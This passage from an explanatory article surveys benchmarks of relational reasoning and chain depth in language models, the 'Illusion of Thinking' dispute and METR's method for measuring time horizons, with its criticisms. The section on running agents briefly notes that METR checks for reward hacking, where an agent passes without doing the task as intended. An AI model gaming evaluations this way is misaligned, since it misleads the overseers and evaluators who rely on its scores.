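| 3 | 16–35% | 25% |
| 4 | 40–47% | 25% |
| 5 | 13–16% | 25% |
| 6 | 7–12% | 25% |

Four mutations were easier than three, which a simple limit on breadth would not predict. With five or six, GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing, so it must have systematically preferred some of the wrong explanations. The table also grows with the number of mutations, from four rows to 64, so size and breadth rise together.

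### Molecules

Average scores on the three main chemistry tasks were 65.7%, 38.1% and 26.0%. Fesser and colleagues present this as a decline with rising complexity, but the first two tasks both have a relational complexity of 2, and each task has its own scoring method.

On the first task, the formula check, guessing gives 50%, and GPT-5.2 scored 50.1%. The models' average score rose from 56% with five molecules to 71% with 50, so a longer list did not make the comparison harder.

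In the second task, the model has to find the largest fragment that all the molecules share. An answer earns half credit for being part of the correct fragment and the other half for containing it. Answering with a single carbon atom should therefore earn about 50%, more than the models averaged. The paper attributes the difference between the first two tasks to operand complexity, since comparing structures is harder than counting atoms.

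The third task gives the model several isomers, molecules made of the same atoms in different arrangements, and asks for all the missing ones. An average of 29 are missing, and the score is the share that the model finds. REL rates this as the broadest of the three tasks because the model has to consider the formula, the possible isomers and the ones already listed. But a chemist could generate the possible structures one by one and check each against the list, so the difficulty may lie mainly in the systematic search and the long answer.

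A worked example in the prompt raised the scores on the three tasks by 6.6, 3.4 and 6.0 points but did not change their order. More reasoning tokens changed the average by only 0.4%.

The researchers also gave a newer model, GPT-5.4, a standard chemistry toolkit for reading molecules. It found 9.4% of the missing isomers, fewer than GPT-5.2 found without the toolkit. However, on questions that gave fewer than 20 molecules, 64% of the isomers it listed were correct, compared with 41% for GPT-5.2. The researchers don't report a score for GPT-5.4 without the toolkit, so the toolkit's effect is unclear. Surge, the isomer-generating program the researchers used to make their own lists, would have been a more useful tool.

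A fourth task shows especially clearly how hard it is to rate complexity. The model picks one fragment from each of up to 50 molecules so that the fragments together contain a set number of, for example, alcohol groups. REL rates the task's complexity as the number of molecules. But when the researchers created the questions, they found the achievable totals by dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into smaller ones and reuses their results. A solver can use the same method, adding one molecule at a time and keeping a list of the totals reached so far.

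REL has no human scores either. In the Harvard Kempner Institute article *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks*, John (2026) describes the tasks as relatively simple for humans. That may be true of the small number puzzles, but few people could compare 50 DNA sequences of a thousand letters each without help.

### Other tests of relational reasoning

Google DeepMind's *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) generates problems about relations, such as finding the shortest chain of friends between two people in a social network. The paper tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. Most did well in networks of ten people, however far apart the two people were, but in larger networks they were reliable only when the chain was no longer than about six links.

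Adding people also makes the text longer, so the researchers compared this with adding irrelevant sentences about the same people and with adding passages from old novels. Adding people reduced accuracy by far the most. This supports REL's claim that the relations in a problem matter more than its length.

Following a chain of friendships mostly tests search and depth. The solver can list one person's friends, then those people's friends, and so on, keeping a written record. Some models were better at giving the exact chain than at counting its links, although anyone who has the chain can count them. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models wrote more when they gave the chain.

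According to *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, most existing benchmarks of relational reasoning are limited because they assume that a solver can always find the answer by combining relations along a path.

Problems that require combining several chains of clues, or paths, come closer to testing breadth. Suppose one chain shows that a house is north or east of the river, and another shows that it is east or south. Only the two together show that it is east. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (2025) found that reasoning models generally did better than ordinary language models on single-path problems about space and time but struggled when they had to combine several paths.

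In *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025) tested a wider range of relations by giving four models 13,640 yes-or-no problems about made-up words. For example, if COR is the same as WUG, and WUG is different from LOM, is COR the same as LOM? Most problems had one to five relevant statements.

All four models were almost perfect on "more than" and "less than", even with five statements. On "same" and "opposite", two Llama models scored 55% and 61%, against 91% and 94% for two of OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models. The instructions allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer, but the reasoning models could still work through the statements first, which may explain much of the gap.

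Problems with more statements do not necessarily have higher relational complexity as Halford and colleagues count it, because a solver can carry forward one relation at a time. For example, to follow a chain of opposites, a solver only needs to remember whether the current word means the same as the first word or the opposite. Raemaekers and colleagues suggest instead that relational complexity is higher in problems with more statements.

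The hardest problems had only two essential statements and asked whether the relations in them were the same. The Llama models scored 47% and 55%, and the reasoning models scored 83% and 84%. Some of the questions were ambiguous. If A is more than B and B is more than C, both relations are "more than", but A might exceed B by five and B might exceed C by twenty, so the researchers acknowledge that a model could reasonably answer no.

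The Ghent team had no human scores for its problems. In a shorter test of the same kind, adults got 80–90% right on most types of relation and about 65% on analogies. By this rough comparison, the reasoning models did at least as well as people, but the questions were different.

### A comparison with people

In the Personal Relation Task, the solver reads how six people are related (as friends, enemies, parents or children) and answers questions such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) gave the same questions to 32 people and five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. Participants also had to write each question as a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)).

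On the two-relation questions that both groups answered, people found the right person 83% of the time and wrote the right formula 71% of the time, while the models averaged about 90% and 96%. The models' overall averages were 80% and 95%, but these include longer questions that people never saw, so they can't be compared directly with the human scores.

The models' accuracy fell as the questions grew from two relations to five, especially when arbitrary letters replaced the names and relations. In this version, Qwen2.5-32B, a model without reasoning training, fell from about 88% to 25% at finding the person. Guessing among the six people would score about 17%. GPT-4.1 still scored 74%.

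This test also measures depth rather than breadth, because the solver looks up one relation at a time and has to remember only the latest person. People might well struggle with five relations too, but the researchers could not afford to test them on more than two.

### Newer models and answers without written steps

Developers have since released stronger models than any in these comparisons, and AI systems proved major mathematical conjectures in 2026, so GPT-5.2's failure to find a rule about neighboring numbers is weak evidence about current systems. The more recent studies mostly measure something narrower than REL does, but some come closer to testing a single step because they stop the model from writing out its reasoning.

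*Slot Machines* (2026) tested whether models could attach facts about two people to the same token. Each model had to answer with its next token, choosing between two objects, so it could not work through the sentence in writing first. Models including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B regularly got these questions wrong, although most models were almost perfect on simple control sentences about one person.

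A model could score 75% without attaching both facts if it always got one right and guessed the other, since the guess would be right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Both were among the models that did no better than guessing on REL's neighbor sums, but that was probably not because they couldn't link two things in one step.

Other researchers measure how many separate links a model can remember. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026), a model reads a list of pairs, each linking a thing to an obligation, then some distracting text, and has to recall one pair. Recall collapses once the list passes a certain length, which varies by model. This limit resembles that of human working memory, but the test measures storage rather than processing, so a model that can store many pairs may still be unable to relate many things in one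 step.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how well 33 models, many of them recent, kept track of a series of swaps. With written reasoning turned off, OpenAI's models could follow only four to seven swaps. Among the 14 models that also had a METR time horizon, those that followed more swaps tended to have longer horizons, but the correlation was only 0.44, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

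## How long a chain of dependent steps can AI systems follow?

The length depends mostly on whether anything catches the system's mistakes. In puzzles that test this, language models working alone have usually made a mistake within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within five. A system that voted on every step followed a chain of more than a million steps. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably get further alone.

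### Finding the longest chain

A task's depth is the number of steps in its longest chain, where each step after the first uses the result of the one before it.

Suppose someone buys three apples at $4 each and two pears at $5 each, with 10% off the total. The two multiplications are independent of each other. The addition depends on both, and the discount depends on the addition. The task therefore has four steps, but its longest chain of dependent steps is three.

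An evaluator can find the depth of a large task by numbering its steps instead of tracing every path. A step that needs no earlier result gets a 1. Any other step gets one more than the highest number among the steps it uses. The highest number in the graph is the depth.

The graph describes one method of doing the task, and another method may have a shorter longest path. For example, helpers can add a long list of numbers in pairs instead of one at a time. So a puzzle designer who wants a deep task has to make sure no such shortcut exists.

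### How mistakes add up

Suppose a solver gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent of one another, and nobody corrects them. The chance of getting d steps right in a row is p multiplied by itself d times, or p^d. A solver that is right 99% of the time does well on short chains and hopelessly on long ones:

| Steps | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
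| 1,000 | 0.004% (about 1 in 23,000) |

A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, has an even chance of finishing a chain of 69 steps. If it made a tenth as many mistakes, it would have an even chance of finishing 693. Small improvements in accuracy can therefore look like large improvements in depth. The constant-hazard model applies the same idea to time, assuming an equal chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task.

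The formula depends on how many steps have to be right, which is not always the depth. In the shopping example all four steps matter, so the chance of success is p^4, although the depth is three. A thousand unrelated sums have a depth of one, but a solver that gets each sum right 99% of the time would get them all right only 0.004% of the time. A score that falls as a task gets longer may therefore reflect the amount of work and not the depth. Depth does affect how far a mistake spreads. An early mistake in a chain usually spoils everything after it, while one wrong sum leaves the other 999 intact.

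Researchers were already making this kind of argument about language models in 2023. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes *Faith and Fate*, an influential paper from that year, as showing that models reuse pieces of reasoning memorized in training and fail badly on chains deeper than those they have seen.

### What checking does

Now suppose that a checker catches every mistake as it happens and lets the solver try again. With one retry, a step fails only if both attempts are wrong, which happens once in 10,000 steps. The solver then completes 1,000 steps about 90% of the time, up from 0.004%. With two retries, it succeeds 99.9% of the time. The retries add little computation, because only about one step in a hundred needs a second attempt.

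An imperfect checker helps less. If it misses one mistake in ten, about one step in 1,000 ends up wrong however many retries the solver gets. The chance of completing 1,000 steps is then about 36%, roughly the same as for 100 steps with no checker. Retrying also doesn't help a solver that makes the same mistake every time.

### Tests that vary the number of steps

Chapra and colleagues tested five models on three kinds of task, varying the number of steps from five to 50, with 40 problems per model at each length. In one, the model tracks a three-by-three grid of numbers as its rows shift and the whole grid rotates. In another, it tracks seven variables that each hold a different digit. In the third, ten characters form alliances and rivalries one at a time, and the model has to work out how each change affects everyone else.

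The researchers then looked for the value of p that best matched each model's scores. The table compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results with the values predicted by p^d.

| Task | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables, measured | 98% | 90% | 80% | 55% |
| Variables, predicted (p = 0.987) | 94% | 88% | 72% | 52% |
| Grid, measured | 58% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Grid, predicted (p = 0.929) | 69% | 48% | 16% | 3% |
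| Alliances, measured | 35% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Alliances, predicted (p = 0.863) | 48% | 23% | 3% | 0.1% |

The formula works well for the variables task. The paper says it fits all three tasks, but on the grid task the measured scores fall much faster than predicted at first and then level off. Luck may be part of the reason, since about 21% of Claude's correct grid answers came after a wrong intermediate step, as did 14.5% of correct answers across the whole benchmark.

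The paper's main result is that the best model could follow only 4.7 alliance steps at a 50% success rate. This number comes from the fitted curve. Claude scored 35% at five steps, the shortest length in the test, so its actual limit was probably lower.

A step in the alliance task is also much bigger than a step in the others. Ten characters make 45 pairs, and one new alliance can change the relations of many of them, so a "five-step" problem takes far more than five pieces of reasoning. Chapra and colleagues suspect that the way language models process text causes the failure. But when they labeled each character's position in the prompt, Claude's score on 15-step problems rose from 0% to 20%. They had no access to specialized reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, but they plan to test them next.

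*seqBench* (2025) found the same exponential decline on another set of puzzles. The success rate fell to about 37% at 85.7 steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and at 1.6 steps for Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model. If errors are independent, the two models get about 98.8% and 54% of steps right, respectively.

### Does more written reasoning help?

A model with no limit on how much it can write should be able to follow a longer chain if it keeps working through the steps, but Petty, Hu and colleagues found in *RELIC* that models often didn't keep going.

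One study gave eight models from spring 2025 a made-up grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. In a tiny example, the rules split S into A and B, A into C and D, and B into E and F, then replace C, D, E and F with four particular symbols, so the grammar can produce only those four symbols in that order. The test used 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of each kind (splitting and replacing), and strings of up to 50 symbols.

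The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 70.4%, and o4-mini scored 59.2%. Guessing would score 50%. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all fell to about the level of guessing with the largest grammars.

With the standard method, a string ten times as long takes about a thousand times as much work. The models' written reasoning grew much more slowly, peaked at about a tenth of the permitted length, and then shrank as the strings got longer. According to GPT-5's classification of their written reasoning, the GPT-4.1 models switched from applying the rules to guessing. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts followed the same pattern.

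These scores don't show how long a chain the models could have followed, because the models stopped trying to follow one. The test also measures the amount of work more than depth, since computer scientists have shown that a machine doing many operations in parallel could check a string in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of its length.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle with five or more levels of difficulty. A program checked every answer. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini more than 70%. The average score fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels.

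The paper also reports that longer reasoning did not reliably make answers more accurate, but it gives no statistics for this. Models tend to write more on harder problems and also get them wrong more often, so long reasoning could accompany failure even if it helps. A fair test would give the same model the same puzzles with different limits on how much it can write. Utsho and colleagues kept the limits fixed as puzzles got harder and counted running out of tokens as a failure.

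They also argue that a sudden collapse suggests a model is matching patterns, because a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually. This doesn't follow if each level needs many more steps than the last, as in the Tower of Hanoi, one of their nine puzzles.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, the shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. But each move stays simple, because a solver who knows the method needs only the current arrangement and the previous move to choose the next one.

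Even if a solver's accuracy on each move never changes, its chance of finishing drops suddenly as disks are added:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success, 99% accuracy per move | Chance of success, 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 0% | 2% |

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that the performance of reasoning models collapsed as puzzles grew larger. It tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. As the puzzles approached the size at which performance collapsed, the models also wrote less, although they had plenty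 of tokens left.

Models did even worse on river-crossing puzzles, in which several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs can cross in 11 trips, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at this size, although it almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. The river crossing has fewer steps but more constraints at each one, because the rule must hold on both banks and in the boat. Shojaee and colleagues suggest another explanation, that examples of larger river crossings are rare on the web and so in the models' training data.

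Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiments were at fault. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, because a boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across safely, yet the models got a zero for failing to solve them.

Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting long answers short. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for firm statistics. These programs show that the models knew the method, but not that they could follow such a long chain themselves, because a computer would work out the 32,767 moves.

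The output limit itself cannot explain the collapse. By Lawsen's estimate of about ten tokens a move, an eight-disk solution takes roughly 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. In a revised reply, Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit and says that they chose to stop early.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, removing the impossible river crossings and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but said their conclusions still held. Models mostly failed the river crossing with only three pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, they made their first wrong move long before the end, at around move 40 with eight disks and within about the first 100 moves with ten.

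Those early mistakes are good evidence that the models did not just run out of space or cut their answers short. A constant error rate of 1% per move would also produce mistakes about that early, since it gives an even chance of a mistake by move 69, however many disks there are. But it would give only 73% accuracy on five-disk puzzles, where Claude's accuracy was nearly perfect. Claude probably made more mistakes per move when there were more disks to keep track of.

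Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to settle the argument by repeating both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out output limits on the Towers of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from where the last one ended. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often moving back and forth endlessly.

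The model did much better on river crossings that had a solution, but the number of steps was a poor guide to their difficulty. The model reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat that held four, which can take up to 200 trips. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. A larger boat allows many ways across, but a boat for three allows very few, so the model had to search for them.

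Both sides of the dispute were partly right. Apple's researchers found that models do make mistakes in long chains of steps, but they also tested the models on impossible puzzles and read too much into the sudden collapse in accuracy.

### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*).

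The researchers made a separate request for every move instead of asking one model for the whole solution. Each request contained the method, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new arrangement, which went into the next request. Because each request covered only one step, the model could not lose its place in a long text.

The model still made a mistake about once in 1,000 steps, which would almost certainly ruin a chain of a million. The researchers therefore had the model answer each step several times and accepted the first answer to get three more votes than any other. If mistakes are independent, a wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion steps, and the million-step chain succeeds 99.9% of the time. At the same error rate, requiring a lead of four votes would give the same success rate for a billion steps.

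Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one and the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In the experiment, very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

The result shows that a system can follow an extremely long chain of dependent steps even if the model inside it is unreliable, but not that the model could plan such a chain. The researchers supplied the method and divided the task into single moves in advance. They also chose a puzzle in which a short description of the disks contains everything needed for the next step. In many real tasks, such as debugging a large program, it is much harder to say what counts as a step or what information to pass on.

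### Answering at once

Without written reasoning, a model must do all its work in the computation that produces its next token, and that computation has a fixed number of stages. Petty and colleagues note that this sets a theoretical limit on what the model can compute, and that written reasoning raises the limit.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) measured how much models depend on their written reasoning. The researchers let each model reason about a problem, replaced that text with meaningless filler, and made the model answer immediately. This lowered the accuracy of four models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. On the harder 2024 problems from AIME, an American high school math competition, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell by 82 points.

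The order of the reasoning mattered too. Shuffling its tokens reduced accuracy on MATH-500 to 33%, the same as with no reasoning, although the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts. Larger models solved more problems without written reasoning, but the share of problems for which they needed it hardly changed.

*Think Fast* (2026) tracked the same ability over six years, measuring problems by how long they take a person. By mid-2026, the best models could solve, without writing out any reasoning, about half of the problems that take a person a little over three minutes. The paper estimates that this time horizon, the length of problem models can solve half the time, has doubled about every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). Time horizons for models that can write out their reasoning have doubled about twice as fast.

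A three-minute problem may have many steps or few, so the researchers also measured problems by how many tokens o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needs to solve them. Without writing out their reasoning, the best models could solve problems that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure has doubled every 437 days. Token counts reflect the number of reasoning steps a little better than minutes do, but o3-mini may write many tokens for one step or repeat itself. The swap-tracking test described earlier measures dependent steps more directly.

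### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs are a much harder test than the Tower of Hanoi, because the solver has to find the steps as well as carry them out. The solver can write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Checking is essential for very long proofs. If a system averaged one uncaught mistake per million lines, the chance that a proof of 10 million lines had no mistakes would be about 1 in 22,000. With Lean, the system can detect a wrong step, try another, and build only on steps that have passed.

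The number of lines in a proof doesn't measure its depth, since many parts don't depend on one another. It also doesn't measure how much reasoning the theorem requires, since the same theorem can have both a long proof and a short one.

Translating a known proof into Lean is a different test from finding a new one. Mathematicians have known the main steps in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, so a system writing a Lean version can follow them, although it still has to fill in an enormous number of details correctly. A system trying to prove something for the first time has to find the steps itself, though Lean can reject wrong ones.

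## How is an AI system's time horizon measured?

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The calculation is short, and most of the dispute is about the human times used in it.

### Choosing the tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of METR's paper, Kwa, West and colleagues used 170 tasks from three sources. They wrote 66 one-step tasks, which take people between one and 30 seconds, to measure models as weak as GPT-2. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to about 30 hours. The other seven were machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, each counted as eight hours.

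Every task comes with written instructions and a scoring program. Someone new to the project should be able to complete the task without asking a colleague anything.

METR also requires each task to be a coherent unit of work, so it does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task. The same rule excludes searching ten million words of text for a few facts, since many people could split the reading.

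The rule removes the clearest cases in which human time measures only size. For the remaining tasks, human time is closer to a measure of depth, though still not the same. A programmer who reads documentation for an hour and then fixes a bug in five minutes has done 65 minutes of work that would be hard to divide among several people, yet the chain of dependent reasoning may be short.

### Timing people

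METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It recorded their screens and paid bonuses for success and speed. The professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes because the slowest time affects it more. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR estimated that ordinary averages would make its human times about 25% longer.

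Some tasks have no measured human completion time. For 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time from practice runs and similar tasks. On the RE-Bench problems, people worked for a fixed period of about eight hours, and an agent had to reach their average score to pass.

### Running the agents

METR tries out a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it, and then runs it six times on each real task, for roughly a thousand runs in total. Software and people look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and reviewers correct the scores. METR says the process takes at least a week or two.

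Each run counts as a success or a failure, so an agent that gets most of the way to the pass mark on an eight-hour problem scores the same as one that does nothing. METR also gives less weight to tasks that come in families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so four crossword tasks together count as two.

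### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and some successes and failures for every task. It fits a curve to them, using the formula

logit p = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). It is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. The computer chooses the α and β that best fit the agent's results. α sets the curve's position along the time scale, and β sets how much each doubling of human time lowers the odds of success.

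Suppose β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 120 minutes. The logit is zero at 120 minutes, so α is 0.6 × log₂ 120, or about 4.14. At the 80% horizon, the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than 120 minutes, or about 24 minutes.

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
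| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The curve is an average over tasks, so individual tasks may not follow it. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a change at one end also moves the other. Suppose the agent in the table gets better at eight-hour tasks and stays the same on short ones. The best fit might now have a 50% horizon of 180 minutes and a β of 0.4. Its 80% horizon would then fall from 24 minutes to 16, even though the agent got no worse at any task. METR acknowledges this problem in its January note and says a more flexible curve would be better.

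Something similar may have affected Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon was four hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, no better than that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that the chart shows little about reliability. METR agrees that nobody should hand over every task below a system's 50% horizon, but it cannot measure a 99% horizon with the tasks it has. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of human completion time, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would succeed only 98% of the time, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

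### Item response theory

METR adapted its curve from item response theory, a family of statistical models that test designers use. A designer may not know how hard each question is or how able each student is. Item response theory estimates both together from the right and wrong answers. In its simplest form,

logit p = θ − b

where θ is the student's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the student has an even chance. A student whose ability is one point higher than the difficulty has a 73% chance.

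When the students are AI systems and the questions are tasks, b is a task's latent difficulty. If two tasks each take people an hour, but nine out of ten systems solve the first and only two solve the second, item response theory rates the second as harder. METR's method rates them as equally difficult because it uses the logarithm of human time in place of b.

METR gives up that information to get a scale people can understand. Abilities in item response theory are on an arbitrary scale, since adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. People can't interpret an ability of 3.2 on its own, but they know how long two hours is. The drawback is that any error in the human times carries over into the horizons.

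The two methods can also work together. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory and a flexible curve to recompute the horizons of 26 AI systems, dropping the assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. The new horizons were better at predicting results held back from the fitting.

### The figures so far

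Lee gives these 50% horizons, as METR reported them in spring 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. Kwa and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025. But their estimate depended on which models and tasks they used. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, and a different set of software tasks gave about 70 days.

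These later horizons come from Time Horizon 1.1, a set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) released in January with more long tasks than before. The larger set made the estimates more precise. METR calculates a range around each horizon by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its tasks and runs and recalculating the horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of this range fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times.

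The new task set also became too easy for the latest models. To find where a system's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and its estimated horizon ranged from five to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of about 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

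According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and found in November 2026 that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. After the release of Time Horizon 1.1, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, had estimated the pace at about tenfold per year, up from 3.3-fold at METR's original rate, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

The difference greatly affects forecasts. By extrapolating their trend, Kwa and colleagues projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 that grew tenfold a year would reach 167 hours around May 2027. But METR does not trust measurements beyond 16 hours.

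### How wrong could the human times be?

Nathan Witkin thinks the chart can't be fixed. He objects that METR timed only about three people per task, recruited them mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and paid them by the hour ($50 to $100), so slower workers earned more.

The bonus for speed did not fix this. The person who finished a task first received their hourly rate times the average time people took. For someone paid $75 an hour on a task that averaged two hours, the bonus was $150. With three people on the task, each had about a one-in-three chance of winning, so the bonus was worth about $50, less than the $75 they would earn by spending an extra hour. But a professional with other paid work available has little reason to drag out a task, and METR was recording the screen. The incentive was badly designed, but we can't tell from that how much it slowed people down.

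METR asked contractors to fix issues in its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. If the same ratio held for METR's tasks, the roughly five-hour tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could manage would take someone who knew the project between 16 minutes and an hour. METR responds that its horizons describe how long tasks take a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. That definition is fair but easy to forget when reading the chart.

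METR's choice to ignore failed attempts instead shortens its estimates of how long tasks take people. If two people finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after five, METR records two hours. It excluded failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but it acknowledges that counting them would lengthen its estimates.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much these choices matter by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results:

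| Change to METR's analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Ranges around horizons widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume everyone METR timed was unusually fast or slow | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

Witkin correctly objected that METR's published ranges leave out uncertainty about the human times. A 14% widening is modest, though Witkin had guessed that this uncertainty was enormous. The factor of 2.3 is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know a particular model's horizon.

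The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every recorded human time is double the true time, every horizon is also doubled, and the time between doublings stays the same. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven. An expert might finish a task recorded as long in a fraction of that time but could hardly speed up a three-second one, so the true range of human times would be narrower and the true growth in horizons slower.

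An error in recorded task times distorts the measured growth rate more when the tasks span a narrower range of lengths. METR's original tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks and become twice too long for the longest. The true range would then be 12.3 doublings, and METR would have overstated the growth rate by about 8%. The range from 30 minutes to 16 hours is only five doublings, so the same error there would overstate growth by 25%.

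So the long-run trend is fairly reliable, but the recent acceleration is less so. METR's January note credits this worry to a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks had no measured human completion time. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had still timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out bias from METR giving harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

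Errors in measuring the length of short tasks can also make growth look too slow. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent 25% to 75% of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might contain only two and a half minutes of problem solving. This overhead inflates the times for short tasks most, which is the opposite of the error Witkin describes.

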